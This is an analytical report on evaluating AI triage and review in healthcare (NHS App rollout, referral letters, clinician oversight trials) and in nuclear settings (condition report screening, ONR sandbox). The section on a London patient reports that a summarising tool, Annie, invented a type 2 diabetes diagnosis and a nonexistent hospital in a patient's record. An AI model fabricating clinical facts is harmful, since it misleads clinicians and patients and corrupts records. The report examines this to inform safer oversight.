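In live use, clinicians don't accept everything either. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 clinicians at a Dutch-speaking site sent 919 messages. They started from the model's draft for 58% of them, and only about a quarter of the 919 kept more than a tenth of the draft's text. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors with and without the chatbot's help. The doctors who had its help may have thought for themselves, or they may have ignored it. Neither result shows how many wrong statements the clinicians would have caught.

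### Reviewing a summary

Reviewers who see only a summary have little chance of spotting an omission, and clinicians miss many even when they have more information. Fox and colleagues collected published results to compare with those of their automated judges. In one study, physicians caught about a quarter to a third of planted errors and a similar share of the omissions. In another, clinicians who had the source document found 50.4% of omissions. The tasks differed, so access to the source may not explain the whole gap. Twelve radiologists had the easier task of spotting missing words and found 61.8% on average, but individual scores ranged from 42% to 92%. A patient's protection could therefore depend heavily on who is on duty.

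Review works better when the error is visible in the text. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that pace, editing 10,000 summaries would take 750 hours.

Software can list possible omissions for the reviewer to check. *OmitEHR* (2026) tested a tool that ranks likely omissions on 25 hospital summaries written by a model. Two clinicians each reviewed the tool's top ten suggestions for every summary. At least one of them judged 141 of the 250 suggestions to be clinically meaningful omissions, compared with 83 of 250 suggestions from a language model used as a judge. For 24 of the 25 summaries, both clinicians confirmed at least one omission.

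A list like this turns an open-ended search into a series of quick checks. But it may discourage the reviewer from looking for anything else, and the test doesn't show how many omissions the tool failed to list. The clinicians also agreed on only 71 of the 141. A hospital would have to decide in advance which omissions count as dangerous.

### Accepting the low-risk cases automatically

In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, Zhou and Li (May 2026) tested using disagreement between models to decide which messages a person should review. They used 300 messages that patients had written to an online health service. A model first labelled each message as self-care, a scheduled visit, urgent review within 24 to 48 hours, or emergency care. Two researchers, neither acting as a clinician adjudicator, then checked and corrected the labels.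 Zhou and Li compared five pairings of models. If both models in a pair chose the same label, the simulated service accepted it. Otherwise, it sent the message to a person.

The models in a pair disagreed on 32.0% to 42.7% of messages. When they agreed, the reliability of the answer depended heavily on the label:

| Label both models chose | Messages per pair | Share that were right |
|---|---|---|
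| Self-care | 47–75 | 90.7–97.9% |
| Scheduled visit | 35–61 | 54.0–63.4% |
| Urgent review | 57–66 | 23.7–27.0% |
| Emergency care | 18–28 | 45.0–55.6% |

Zhou and Li therefore suggest that a future service might accept agreed self-care labels automatically, with an audit, while people review every urgent or emergency label and every disagreement. In their test, this would have let 16% to 25% of messages through without review. That share could be larger in a service with fewer serious cases, because the researchers deliberately included more of them than usual.

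The most dangerous errors may be in labels that are wrong less often. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 agreed on "urgent" for 66 messages, and 49 of those labels were wrong. At least 33 of the 49 were over-triage, because the test contained only 26 emergencies and the pair had correctly identified ten of them. Checking the urgent labels would therefore have spared many patients an unnecessary urgent review. Self-care is the lowest grade, so every wrong self-care label is an under-triage. Each pair of models made between one and seven of these errors, and under the proposed policy nobody would have seen them before the patient got the answer.

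The best pair made one error in 47 agreed self-care labels, which is consistent with a true error rate of almost 10%. The four leading models graded none of the 26 emergencies two or more levels too low, which is somewhat reassuring but still consistent with a rate of up to 11%. Most of the models were small, and newer ones may well do better. Zhou and Li acknowledge that their simulated results are an upper limit, because they assumed that reviewers correct every case they receive.

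### Whether confidence predicts errors

A simpler design uses one model and sends its least confident answers to a person. This works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. Zhou and Li asked their models to state high, medium or low confidence but didn't test whether these ratings predicted errors. Human checkers kept 85% of the labels in a set of 40 examples chosen partly for the labelling model's high confidence, compared with 62% in the main test set. This suggests that confidence and accuracy may be related, but the 40 examples were also chosen because they were clear cases, which may explain the difference.

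Other evidence is discouraging. In RadSaFE-200, confidence was only slightly lower on dangerous errors than on correct answers, and the uncertainty signal that Hakim and colleagues tested would have tended to send reviewers the better translations. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that models cannot reliably signal uncertainty, although they didn't measure this. A hospital would have to test the signal on its own letters and count how many dangerous errors fall below the chosen confidence threshold.

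### A worked example

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model grades 10,000 letters, of which 500 are urgent, and misses 20 of those. The hospital can review 20% of the letters. The letters flagged for review include 14 of the 20 misses (70%), and reviewers correct about 11 of those (80%). About nine urgent patients remain in the routine queue. If the flags are no better than chance, they capture only four misses, reviewers correct about three, and about 17 urgent patients remain in the queue.

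| Review | Letters read | Hours at three minutes each | Misses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Every letter | 10,000 | 500 | 4 |
| 20%, flags capture 70% of misses | 2,000 | 100 | about 9 |
| 20%, flags no better than chance | 2,000 | 100 | about 17 |

Reviewers have the same workload in the last two rows, so a manager who counts only reviewed letters could not tell a useful system from a nearly useless one.

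The 80% catch rate is also optimistic. If reviewers caught only a third of the misses they saw, as in the more pessimistic study of planted errors, about 13 misses would remain after reviewing every letter and about 15 after reviewing only the letters picked out by good flags. Even with good flags, only one in 143 letters that reviewers read would contain a miss, whereas researchers in the experiments on wrong advice often planted errors in a third or half of the cases. Reviewers who almost never find an error have good reason to trust the model, so they may read less carefully.

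Reviewers can also introduce errors. Wu and colleagues randomised which resources 101 US physicians could use when writing patient management plans. Access to a model improved the plans, but the physicians often left out valuable actions it suggested. In triage, the equivalent error is downgrading a letter that the model correctly marked as urgent. If flags chosen at random included 96 correctly graded urgent letters and reviewers wrongly downgraded 2% of them, this would add about two misses and cancel most of the benefit. A hospital could let a single reviewer raise a grade but require a second opinion to lower it.

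To find out whether the flags capture 70% of misses, somebody has to read the letters that weren't flagged. If a full check of 10,000 letters found that the flags had captured 14 of 20 misses, the true capture rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. An audit of only 500 letters, drawn at random from the roughly 9,500 graded as routine, would find one miss on average, and about a third of such audits would find none.

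### Loss of skill

A reviewer can lose the ability to do the job unaided. The only direct evidence Sánchez found comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland before and after their clinics introduced software that points out possible growths. In procedures without the software, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after it. The study compared two three-month periods without randomisation, so a change in the mix of patients or the season could also explain the drop. It doesn't show whether any loss of skill lasts.

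Reading letters is a different skill, so these results don't show how quickly a triage nurse would lose it. But a nurse who sees only flagged letters gets little practice with ordinary ones, which she would have to grade if the model went down. New staff might never learn to grade them. Sánchez suggests that hospitals evaluate regular tests of unaided performance as a safety indicator. Having nurses grade a weekly batch of letters without the model would keep them in practice and provide new data on the model's misses.

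### Designs that help the reviewer

The best evidence that people and software can work well together comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial of nearly 106,000 women. Sánchez reports that AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two people, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. The researchers also counted cancers that appeared between screening rounds, since these would include any that the new method had missed. The rate was no worse, at 1.55 per 1,000 compared with 1.76. A triage service could follow up patients graded as routine in the same way.

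Sánchez's explanation is that review works when the reader can check the output with little effort, though nobody has tested this directly. A radiologist can quickly look at a marked spot on an image, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much of the reasoning needed to make one. Likewise, a nurse can confirm in seconds that a highlighted phrase mentions weight loss, but she has to read the whole letter to confirm that it contains no red flag.

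Showing reviewers the source passages makes a model's answer easier to check, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions before and after seeing a model's answer with citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the physician had been right and the model was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no citation supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so the wrong answers that seemed well supported may have been more plausible anyway. Still, a hospital shouldn't assume that a quotation beside the triage grade will keep reviewers from accepting a wrong grade. Other kinds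 of explanation have a mixed record too. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations failed to remove the harm from biased advice.

The physicians in that dermatology study had committed to an answer first, and many still gave up a correct one. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, nevertheless makes a theoretical case for this order. He argues that engineers who read an AI's list of hazards first think of a narrower range of hazards, spend most of their effort checking the AI's entries, and doubt any hazard of their own that the list lacks. He models these three effects as multiplying together, so if each left an engineer with 80% of their ability, together they would leave 51%. These figures are illustrative, and the paper reports no measurements. He recommends that people work independently of the AI and combine the results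 afterwards, or at least finish their own analysis before consulting it.

Trials haven't settled whether the human or the model should judge first. *AI Consilium* reports that in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians did better than with conventional resources whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Having a nurse grade every letter first would save no reading time, so in triage this approach may be most useful on the sample of letters set aside for audit. Nuclear schedules change less often and each change matters more, so an independent human check of every change that affects access may be practical.

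A warning that varies from case to case can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases using recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped. The traffic light would also miss errors that all the models share.

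Finally, a hospital can plant letters with known errors in the reviewers' queue and remove them before anyone books an appointment. With 100 planted errors, it could estimate an 80% correction rate to within about eight points. Reviewers would also see errors more often. In the worked example, adding 40 planted letters to the 2,000 flagged ones would raise the frequency of errors from about one in 143 letters to one in 38. None of these trials tested whether more frequent errors keep people alert. The hospital should build the planted letters from misses found in its audits so that they are realistic.

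## Health service deployments, trials and incident reports

In July 2026, NHS England announced a wider rollout of an AI triage tool in the NHS App. NHS England expects the tool to reach more than 200,000 patients within 12 months and all the app's users by April 2028. Patients describe their problem and answer follow-up questions based on what they say. The tool then directs them to a service, such as a GP appointment, a pharmacy or A&E, or gives clinicians the information they need to set priorities. According to NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*, the rollout follows a successful trial at Wealden Ridge Medical Partnership, a rural Sussex practice with 23,000 patients. The number of people queuing by phone fell by 29%, and patient satisfaction held steady.

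The tool sorts requests from patients rather than letters from GPs, but under-triage has a similar effect in both cases. Someone who needs care quickly waits for it or goes to the wrong place.

### What the Sussex result measures

The length of the phone queue measures access. If the tool wrongly sent a patient with chest pain to a pharmacy, the queue would still get shorter, so a shorter queue doesn't show that the advice was right. Access affects safety, since some people who give up on a busy line at 8am are seriously ill. But showing that the tool is safe requires a count of the urgent patients it missed, which NHS England did not give when it announced the rollout.

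Even as a measure of access, the 29% is hard to interpret. Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* says NHS England has not published how many patients used the tool, whether demand moved from the phone to online requests, or whether the practice's total workload fell. Stan (2026), in *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul*, adds that no independent source has published the figure. In LBC's *AI triage tool unveiled as part of NHS app*, the health secretary describes the result as about a third fewer calls in the 8am rush. That is a different quantity, because a queue also gets shorter when a practice answers its phones faster.

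### Clinician review and the software behind the tool

Accounts of how clinicians check the tool's output differ. HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026) describes a tool that writes a summary for a clinician to review before the practice contacts the patient by phone or text. UKNIP's *Health Secretary Defends NHS AI Triage Rollout to 200000 Patients* reports that clinicians will review all the AI's advice during the trial and can override it, but that doesn't establish what will happen after the trial. NHS England's own description doesn't rule out the tool directing some patients to a service itself. If it does, a clinician may see those cases only afterwards, or never.

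NHS England did not name the supplier in its announcement. In March 2026 its digital products director, Liz Clow, said that it was working with third-party technology and piloting with "a couple of GP practices" that were already buying AI triage systems. In Pulse's *‘GP in your pocket’ AI function necessary to meet patient demand*, she described starting with user research, then running trials with very small groups before expanding.

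One candidate is Visiba Triage. The University of Oxford is testing it at the same Sussex practice, through the NHS App, from March 2026 to August 2027, but has not said that it is the national tool. In its sales listing, Visiba describes a medical device that takes a patient's history, gives clinicians an urgency rating and a list of possible diagnoses, and has configurable levels of automation. None of this shows whether a language model chooses the urgency rating. Triage systems of this kind often combine machine learning with fixed clinical rules, so even good results from the NHS App might be weak evidence of how well a language model would perform when reading letters.

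Visiba Triage has some published safety evidence. *Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence vs General Practitioners Decision-Making in Same-Day Appointments Triage*, a preprint, compared its ratings with those of GPs for 649 patients who asked for same-day appointments in the first half of 2024. The two agreed on 83.7% of cases across eight levels of urgency, with a kappa of 0.69. If that is the ordinary kappa, they would have agreed on about 47% by chance, which suggests that most requests fell into a few of the eight levels. The tool was more likely to over-triage than under-triage, and GPs reclassified none of its non-urgent cases as emergencies.

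The abstract doesn't give the number of emergencies, and the result is less reassuring if there were few. If there were 30, missing none would still be consistent with a miss rate of up to 9.5%. The study also used GPs' ratings as the comparison, not what later happened to the patients.

The system in the Oxford trial uses information from patients' medical records, which the earlier version lacked. The trial's stated aims are to find out whether the system reduces waits for same-day care, improves continuity and offers value for money. They do not include checking for missed urgent cases, though the team may still do so.

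A broader evaluation of AI triage at patients' first contact with the NHS is also in progress and due to finish at the end of January 2027. In the study plan, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation*, Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues (2026) report finding little evidence on how well such systems work in general practice and even less on how to evaluate them. They plan to produce a framework for monitoring, but the expansion to 200,000 patients will be well under way before it exists.

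In October 2025, the government promised Parliament that the NHS App's triage would meet stringent clinical safety standards and be rigorously evaluated (Parallel Parliament, *NHS*, 2025). Three months later, a minister said that nobody had yet estimated the resources needed for continuous monitoring (Parallel Parliament, *NHS*, 2026).

### Other triage systems in general practice

Many practices already use AI triage from private suppliers. Digital Health's *AI tool allows a million patients to book appointments via NHS App* reports that more than 200 practices and networks, covering about three million patients, use Smart Triage. Healthcare Management's *AI smart triage GP booking system integrated with the NHS App* reports results on waits, calls and satisfaction.

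Anima's *50 000 requests in 10 weeks* gives the supplier's own figures for a group of practices with 115,770 patients. The practices handled 51,058 requests between 1 January and 11 March 2026, and the software flagged an average of 38% as urgent, or roughly 19,000. Flagging so many requests may well mean the software misses few emergencies, but it also makes the urgent queue long, and readers cannot judge either effect without knowing which flags were right.

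Some suppliers offer fully automated triage. GP Triage (2026) advertises an "autonomous triage and booking platform" that decides how urgent a request is and where it should go, so clinicians need not triage every request by hand. Shaw and colleagues found that fully automated systems are not widespread in the NHS.

Language models built for triage are also in development. TelcoNews UK's *OneAdvanced & NVIDIA test sovereign AI for NHS triage* (2026) describes one trained on patients' online requests that beat a control group of GPs at sorting requests into categories. This was a benchmark test and has the limits of any test on written cases.

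Evaluation tends to come after deployment. ISRCTN, a register of clinical studies, lists a University of Manchester evaluation of an AI triage device that was already in routine use. The evaluation was due to run from April 2022 to April 2026, and its entry shows no results. Finding out which tools are in use also takes some work. For a report on the South East of England, NHS England (2025) combined suppliers' own answers with a list of 54 AI tools from 46 suppliers, information from regional NHS staff, and observations by teams working with practices.

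### Specialist referral letters

No published account appears to report how many urgent patients a language model missed when grading specialist referral letters, either in live use or in shadow running. Shadow running means letting the model grade live cases while people still make every decision. The nearest live example, the Chilean software in the review by Lim Fung and colleagues, doesn't grade urgency. Staff used it voluntarily to correct human misclassifications, so those who ignored it were no worse off than before.

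*Multistage machine learning model for automated referral triage in pain medicine* proposes a model, not a language model, that would choose the procedure to schedule for each referred patient. At first, nurse practitioners or physician assistants would review every recommendation. In the later, more automated version, they would review a case only when the model gave two options very similar probabilities. Like other checks that rely on a model's confidence, this protects patients only if the model's errors tend to occur in those cases.

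A hospital that wanted to rely on experience elsewhere would have very little to cite, but this lack of outcome data doesn't show that automated grading is unsafe. Foley and colleagues note that nobody has systematically brought together the evidence on safety and implementation for referral letters, so some services may have useful records they haven't published. Services that rely on human triage rarely publish their missed cases either.

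### Trials of language models as assistants

The evidence is better for language models that help clinicians. In China, a randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist, enrolled 2,069 patients at two medical centres. Some patients used the chatbot alone, some used it with help from staff, and others went without it. Specialists received the chatbot's report before the consultation. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used it alone and 4.41 minutes for those who went without it, a drop of about 29%. Doctors also rated care coordination much higher.

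In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, studied a tool called AI Consult. It ran a language model in the background of each visit and showed the clinician a green, yellow or red signal, with red marking a possible serious error. The study compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The share of patients who later said they felt no better was 3.8% with the tool and 4.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI supplied the model and helped run the study, so independent replication would be valuable.

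Neither result shows what would happen if the model made the decisions. At Penda, a clinician examined the patient, formed a view and could ignore a bad suggestion. Suppose an assistant gave good advice in one-fifth of the cases where the clinician was about to make a mistake, and nonsense in every other case. It would reduce errors by 20% if clinicians always recognised the nonsense, but would be disastrous if it decided alone. A real model is much better than that, but its error rate still can't be inferred from the reduction in clinicians' errors.

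In the PreA trial, too, a specialist saw every patient soon after they used the chatbot and could ask about anything it had missed. But in referral triage, a patient whose letter goes into the routine queue may not see a specialist for months. To test whether a model could replace staff in grading letters, researchers would have to have each grade the same letters independently, compare the grades, and follow up the patients.

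### A false diagnosis in a London patient's record

In July 2025, Fortune reported that a man in London had been invited to diabetic eye screening although he did not have diabetes. His GP practice used Annie, a tool made by Anima that summarises incoming medical documents and suggests codes for the patient's record. The man had had tonsillitis, but the summary in his record described type 2 diabetes and probable angina caused by coronary artery disease. It also named a hospital that does not exist, on "Care Road" in "Health City".

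A simple program could have stopped the error by looking for the hospital in a list of real ones or searching the original document for any mention of diabetes. Fortune's account doesn't mention any such check.

The next safeguard was a staff member who reviewed the summary and noticed the mistake. According to a doctor who spoke to Fortune for the NHS, the reviewer was then distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one. He called it a one-off human error and stressed that a person reviews every document. Both points may be true, but the software had invented the medical history that needed correcting, and it let the reviewer save the uncorrected version as if it were approved.

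Once the wrong diagnosis was in the record, later steps were less likely to catch it. A screening service invites people whose GP records list diabetes and has no reason to reread the documents behind each entry. The error was found because the patient was surprised by the letter and a nurse taking his blood questioned the diagnosis. Checking the diagnosis was not part of the nurse's task, and informal checks like this disappear when software takes over a role.

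The patient came to little physical harm, though a false record of heart disease and diabetes could have affected later treatment. The invitation also gave him a chance to notice the error. If the summary had instead left out a real diagnosis of diabetes, no invitation would have arrived, and a newly diagnosed patient might not have known to expect one. Omissions are therefore likely to be underreported compared with invented facts.

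### Unprocessed letters at NHS Shared Business Services

Information flows run by people have failed on a far larger scale. NHS Shared Business Services, a company part-owned by the Department of Health, had a contract to redirect misaddressed medical correspondence to the right GPs in three areas of England. In 2017 the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, reported that the company had left about 709,000 items unprocessed, including test results and treatment plans.

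The company had known since January 2014 that the backlog posed a risk to patients, but it didn't tell NHS England or the Department until March 2016. By the end of May 2017, reviewers had found 1,788 cases of potential harm, about one for every 400 items in the backlog, and were still working through them. They had not yet confirmed harm to any patient.

Those letters were lost because staff stored them and managers who knew about the risk didn't act on it, not because software misread them. A language model that sorted post with a few errors in every hundred items would probably have served those patients better. It would therefore be unfair to compare one false diagnosis from an AI tool with an imagined human service that never loses a letter. But 709,000 lost items and one reported AI error don't show that software is safer, because nobody knows how many documents AI tools have summarised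 wrongly without anyone noticing.

The unprocessed letters were also easier to put right than wrong summaries are. The letters were still in storage, so reviewers could count and read them. Wrong summaries look just like the thousands of correct ones in patients' records. To find them, someone has to compare each summary with its source, which is possible only if the practice has kept the source and a record of which summaries the software wrote.

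### Why field data understates harm

Live use can reveal problems that tests on old letters can't, such as a reviewer saving the wrong version, but it is much worse at revealing missed patients. The invented hospital has 2,500 urgent referrals a year, so a model that misses 1% of them would miss 25 patients. Ten might get worse and go back to their GPs, who send new letters that the hospital grades correctly. Another ten might turn out to have nothing serious. The other five might get a late diagnosis, and staff might trace two of those back to the original grade. The hospital would then record two incidents for 25 missed patients.

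Short programmes can miss the outcomes of patients who wait a long time. In the New Zealand case, the woman with rectal cancer waited 18 weeks for her colonoscopy. A ten-week programme like the one Anima describes would have ended before she had it, so its results could have looked excellent without including her outcome.

Overrides are easy to count but can mislead. If clinicians change 8% of a tool's grades in its first month and 2% in its sixth, the tool may have improved, or the clinicians may have stopped reading carefully. The patients who use a tool may also differ from those who avoid it. In a Health Foundation survey that Pulse cites, 49% of respondents said they would use the NHS App's new feature. In the Visiba study, people over 60 were much less satisfied with AI triage than younger people were. If older patients keep phoning, early results will come mostly from younger people,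 who are less likely to have the serious diseases that triage must catch.

Incident reports also have gaps. To file a useful one, staff must notice the harm, connect it to a grade given months earlier, and know that software gave the grade. In a consultation that HTN describes, 65% of respondents said more needed to be done to monitor medical AI in use.

A hospital can improve its chances of finding urgent referrals wrongly graded as routine by checking patient outcomes. Every month it could list the patients who received a cancer diagnosis or had an emergency admission while waiting in the routine queue, and have a specialist reread their letters. This takes far less reading than a random audit. If 25 of roughly 47,500 letters graded as routine were urgent, a random audit of 1,000 would have about a 41% chance of finding at least one. The outcome check still misses patients who go to another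 hospital or whose disease develops slowly, so it works best alongside a random sample.

### A staged rollout with stopping rules

Since harm takes so long to surface, a hospital should give the model responsibility in steps and decide beforehand what would halt each one. The Faculty of Public Health has suggested something similar to the UK regulator, with authorisation in steps that depend on real-world performance and harms. For referral triage, a rollout could look like this:

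| Stage | Who sets the grade | What the hospital can learn | Reasons to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Staff, without seeing the model's grade | Which urgent letters the model or the staff miss | Too many misses by the model |
| Full review | Staff, after seeing the model's grade | Reading time, overrides, errors that reviewers accept | Reviewers accept planted errors, or fall behind |
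| Limited use | The model, in one clinic, with audits | What happens to patients after the model's grades | Serious harm traced to a grade |
| Wider use | The model, with audits in every clinic | Whether performance changes over time | An untested update, or a rise in misses |

Shadow running adds little work because staff already read the letters. The hospital would need about 12,560 referrals, or 13 weeks' intake, to collect 628 urgent letters, enough to support a miss rate under 1% with up to two misses. If the nurse and the model disagreed on 4% of the referrals, two specialists could each read the roughly 500 disputed letters in 25 hours. They should also read a sample of the letters on which the nurse and model agreed, because both may have overlooked the same symptom. The results give a fair comparison with current practice because they include the nurse's misses as well as the model's.

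Shadow running is safe because patients wait according to the nurse's grade, not the model's. For the same reason, the hospital can't see what would have happened if it had used the model's grade. It also can't see how staff behave once the model's grade is on the screen, so full review needs a separate stage.

The hospital should decide in advance how many misses would make it stop the model. Suppose it would accept a miss rate of 0.5% but not 2%, and decides to stop if it finds a sixth miss within the first 500 urgent letters, which take about ten weeks to arrive. A model with a true miss rate of 0.5% would have about a 4% chance of being stopped. At a true rate of 2%, the chance would be about 93%, and the stop would come on average after roughly 300 urgent letters, or six weeks. The hospital can check the count daily without changing these figures, because the rule depends only on whether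 six misses occur within the 500 letters.

All this assumes that the hospital finds every miss. If it finds only half, a model that misses 2% appears to miss 1%, and the chance of stopping it falls from 93% to about 38%. During shadow running and full review, a person reads every letter, so the count should be fairly complete. During limited use it won't be, so the hospital needs a stricter threshold or a larger audit.

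Some errors are serious enough that a single case should halt the rollout. For example, if the model grades as routine a letter that any specialist would call an emergency, the hospital should find out why before it processes more. The pain medicine team plans to retrain its model every six months, and the rollout should also pause while each new version goes through at least a short period of shadow running.

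The NHS App rollout goes from one practice to 200,000 patients and then to everybody. In its announcement, NHS England set the later stages by date and number of patients and named no safety result that would delay them. Patients will still be able to contact their practice in the usual ways, so a practice could switch the tool off and keep working. A hospital can stop its model only if it still has staff to read the letters. In the example, reading the 50,000 letters takes about 48 hours a week, and if the triage nurses have left, their managers will be under strong pressure to explain away the sixth miss.

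## Nuclear evidence: regulator trials, plant deployments and an access schedule worked through

Language models in nuclear plants mostly find documents and draft text. The Diablo Canyon power station in California searches its records with software from Atomic Canyon. If a search assistant brings up the wrong manual, an engineer has a good chance of noticing before anyone acts on it. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) puts chat assistants for operators and designers in the group with the least safety risk, provided that their failures can't interfere with the plant's safety functions. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) reports only limited examples of AI in operational use at nuclear installations, particularly in support of safety functions.

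An access schedule is different because crews rely on it when they enter rooms. Some plants have already begun to automate a comparable role, the screening of condition reports.

### Screening condition reports

Workers at a nuclear plant file a condition report when they find a problem, which can be anything from a cracked pavement to a potentially unsafe operating condition. *CAP Intelligent Advisor*, from the US industry's trade association, NEI, describes the process. A typical US plant gets 10,000 or more reports a year. A team of senior staff reads them and decides how serious each one is and who should deal with it, much as in referral triage. The dangerous error is to classify a serious fault as minor, because the fault may then stay in the plant.

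US plants began to automate this work between 2017 and 2019, before today's language models existed. Their software was trained on tens of thousands of old reports and the staff decisions on them. *Automating Corrective Action Programs in the Nuclear Industry* (2022) gives a detailed account. Nuclearn, a software vendor, wrote it for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body. Researchers have since tried language models on the same task, as an aid to manual review.

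One utility in the EPRI report first had its software fill in the screening committee's form with suggested answers. After about a year, the utility let roughly 10% of reports skip the committee. That year was a weak test of the software's accuracy, because committee members saw its answers before giving their own, and automation bias would have made them more likely to agree. EPRI recommends a better test for the later stages, in which the plant keeps sending a random sample of the automated reports through the normal process without telling reviewers which ones they are.

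EPRI also recommends comparing the software with people instead of expecting perfection. It gives an anecdotal figure of 95% to 99% for the accuracy of manual screening on most decisions. At a plant with 10,000 reports a year, that would mean 100 to 500 wrong answers to each question on the form. Overall accuracy also shows little about how well people or software handle the most serious reports. EPRI gives a typical split between severity levels of 80%, 19% and 1%, so software that never used the top level could still be 99% accurate.

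EPRI decides which reports the software should handle alone by weighing the money saved against the cost of a mistake. In its example, automating a report correctly saves $100 and automating one wrongly costs $2,400, so automation is worthwhile when the software is at least 2,400 / (2,400 + 100), or 96%, likely to be right. The formula for choosing a triage threshold has the same form, and its result depends just as heavily on how serious the dangerous error is. If the mistake left a faulty safety component in service and cost $1 million, the software would have to be 99.99% likely to be right. No plant could rely on a confidence figure that precise, because EPRI acknowledges that the software's figures are almost always somewhat inaccurate in real use. It advises starting with very high thresholds and expects plants to keep screening the most critical reports by hand.

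One claim for this software, from the engineering consultancy Jensen Hughes, sounds much stronger. It describes a neural network that missed none of the reports of high safety significance and raised fewer than 15% false positives. How much this proves depends on how many highly significant reports were in the test. If they make up 1% of all reports, a plant with 10,000 reports a year gets about 100 of them and would need three years to collect the 299 required to claim that the software misses under 1%.

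The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has taken a fairly relaxed view of AI so far. In October 2024, it published a review of its regulations and more than 500 guides, and concluded that they were generally sufficient to accommodate AI. On condition reports specifically, EPRI writes that the first automated systems attracted minimal scrutiny. By 2021 the NRC was paying more attention, but early signs were that its planned framework would focus more on technology that directly affects the plant than on administrative processes such as handling condition reports.

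This makes some sense, because other reviews follow screening and may catch a misfiled report, often with days to spare. People have much less time to catch an error in an access schedule. If software wrongly opens a room at 6pm, a crew may be inside by 7pm.

Scheduling is nonetheless an attractive target for automation. Al Rashdan, Giraud and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Methods to Automate Manual Work Management Activities Using Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that scheduling maintenance costs $1.96 million a year per reactor and that AI could save 67% of it. They based this on estimates of the time staff spend on each step, so it shows how much work AI might take over, but not how safely it would do that work. They considered AI tools for classifying and comparing text more or less ready for use. Tools for reviewing, generating and structuring text still needed development, and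 an access schedule would probably need all three of these functions.

### ONR's sandbox

In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator and the companies it regulates examine a proposed technology together before anyone deploys it. ONR ran one for seven months, ending in March 2026, with money from a government fund for AI. The other regulators were the Environment Agency, the Health and Safety Executive and the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator. Four companies brought AI applications they were considering: Rolls-Royce Submarines, Sellafield, Nuclear Restoration Services and the company building the Hinkley Point C power station. The University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy and the testing company TÜV SÜD also took part. The participants discussed the applications in workshops and drafted parts of mock safety cases.

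Both uses analysed images or video, and neither involved a language model. They relied on supervised learning, in which developers train software on examples that people have labelled.

The first use was checking radiographs (X-ray-style images) of welds for defects such as pores. One AI component would sort the radiographs by whether they show defects, and another would decide which defects needed action. The target is to detect at least 90% of the defects that need action, with 95% confidence, which is the current industry standard. Finding 29 out of 29 such defects would meet it. Any missed defect would be among the cleared images, and a radiographer would check only a sample of these. The developers train and test the software only on images of defects, so their tests can't show how often it would flag a sound weld, even though most welds in service are sound.

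The second use was sorting and measuring nuclear waste. One system would estimate from video how runny a radioactive sludge is, and staff would then decide how far to fill a storage skip. Another would pick out items of waste that need a different disposal route. Its detection performance is currently about 80%, whereas the existing manual process sends nothing to the wrong place. This can be tolerable only if something else catches the errors. A gamma detector that uses no AI checks the radioactivity of the items the AI picks out. Overlooking an item is the more dangerous error, and whether the detector would also catch that depends on the detailed design.

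ONR found no fundamental reason why the proposed concepts would be incompatible with existing regulation, but it states that its findings are not a formal regulatory position. They come from discussions of two applications, based on limited information, and an independent team would assess any real proposal. When ONR announced the results, it went further and claimed the project had demonstrated that a wider range of AI uses "can be pursued safely" under the existing framework. Workshops and mock safety cases can't demonstrate that, and in the report itself ONR leaves that question to be settled in the detailed design of each system.

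### What the sandbox implies for language models

In its brief discussion of generative AI, ONR says the output of software trained for a single task is easier to validate than that of a generative AI with several purposes. When single-task software marks a defect on a radiograph, a person can look at the same spot and see whether the defect is there. To validate an access schedule rewritten by generative AI, a person would have to check every changed line against the note that prompted the change, and then look for lines that should have changed but didn't.

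ONR also wants safety cases to cover the long-term effect of AI on staff skills. It regards this as particularly important where a person makes the final decision or has to step in when the AI is unavailable. Both would apply to a scheduler who approves a model's changes. After two years of approving them, the scheduler might struggle to rebuild the schedule by hand if the model went down during a maintenance outage, when the plant can't easily wait.

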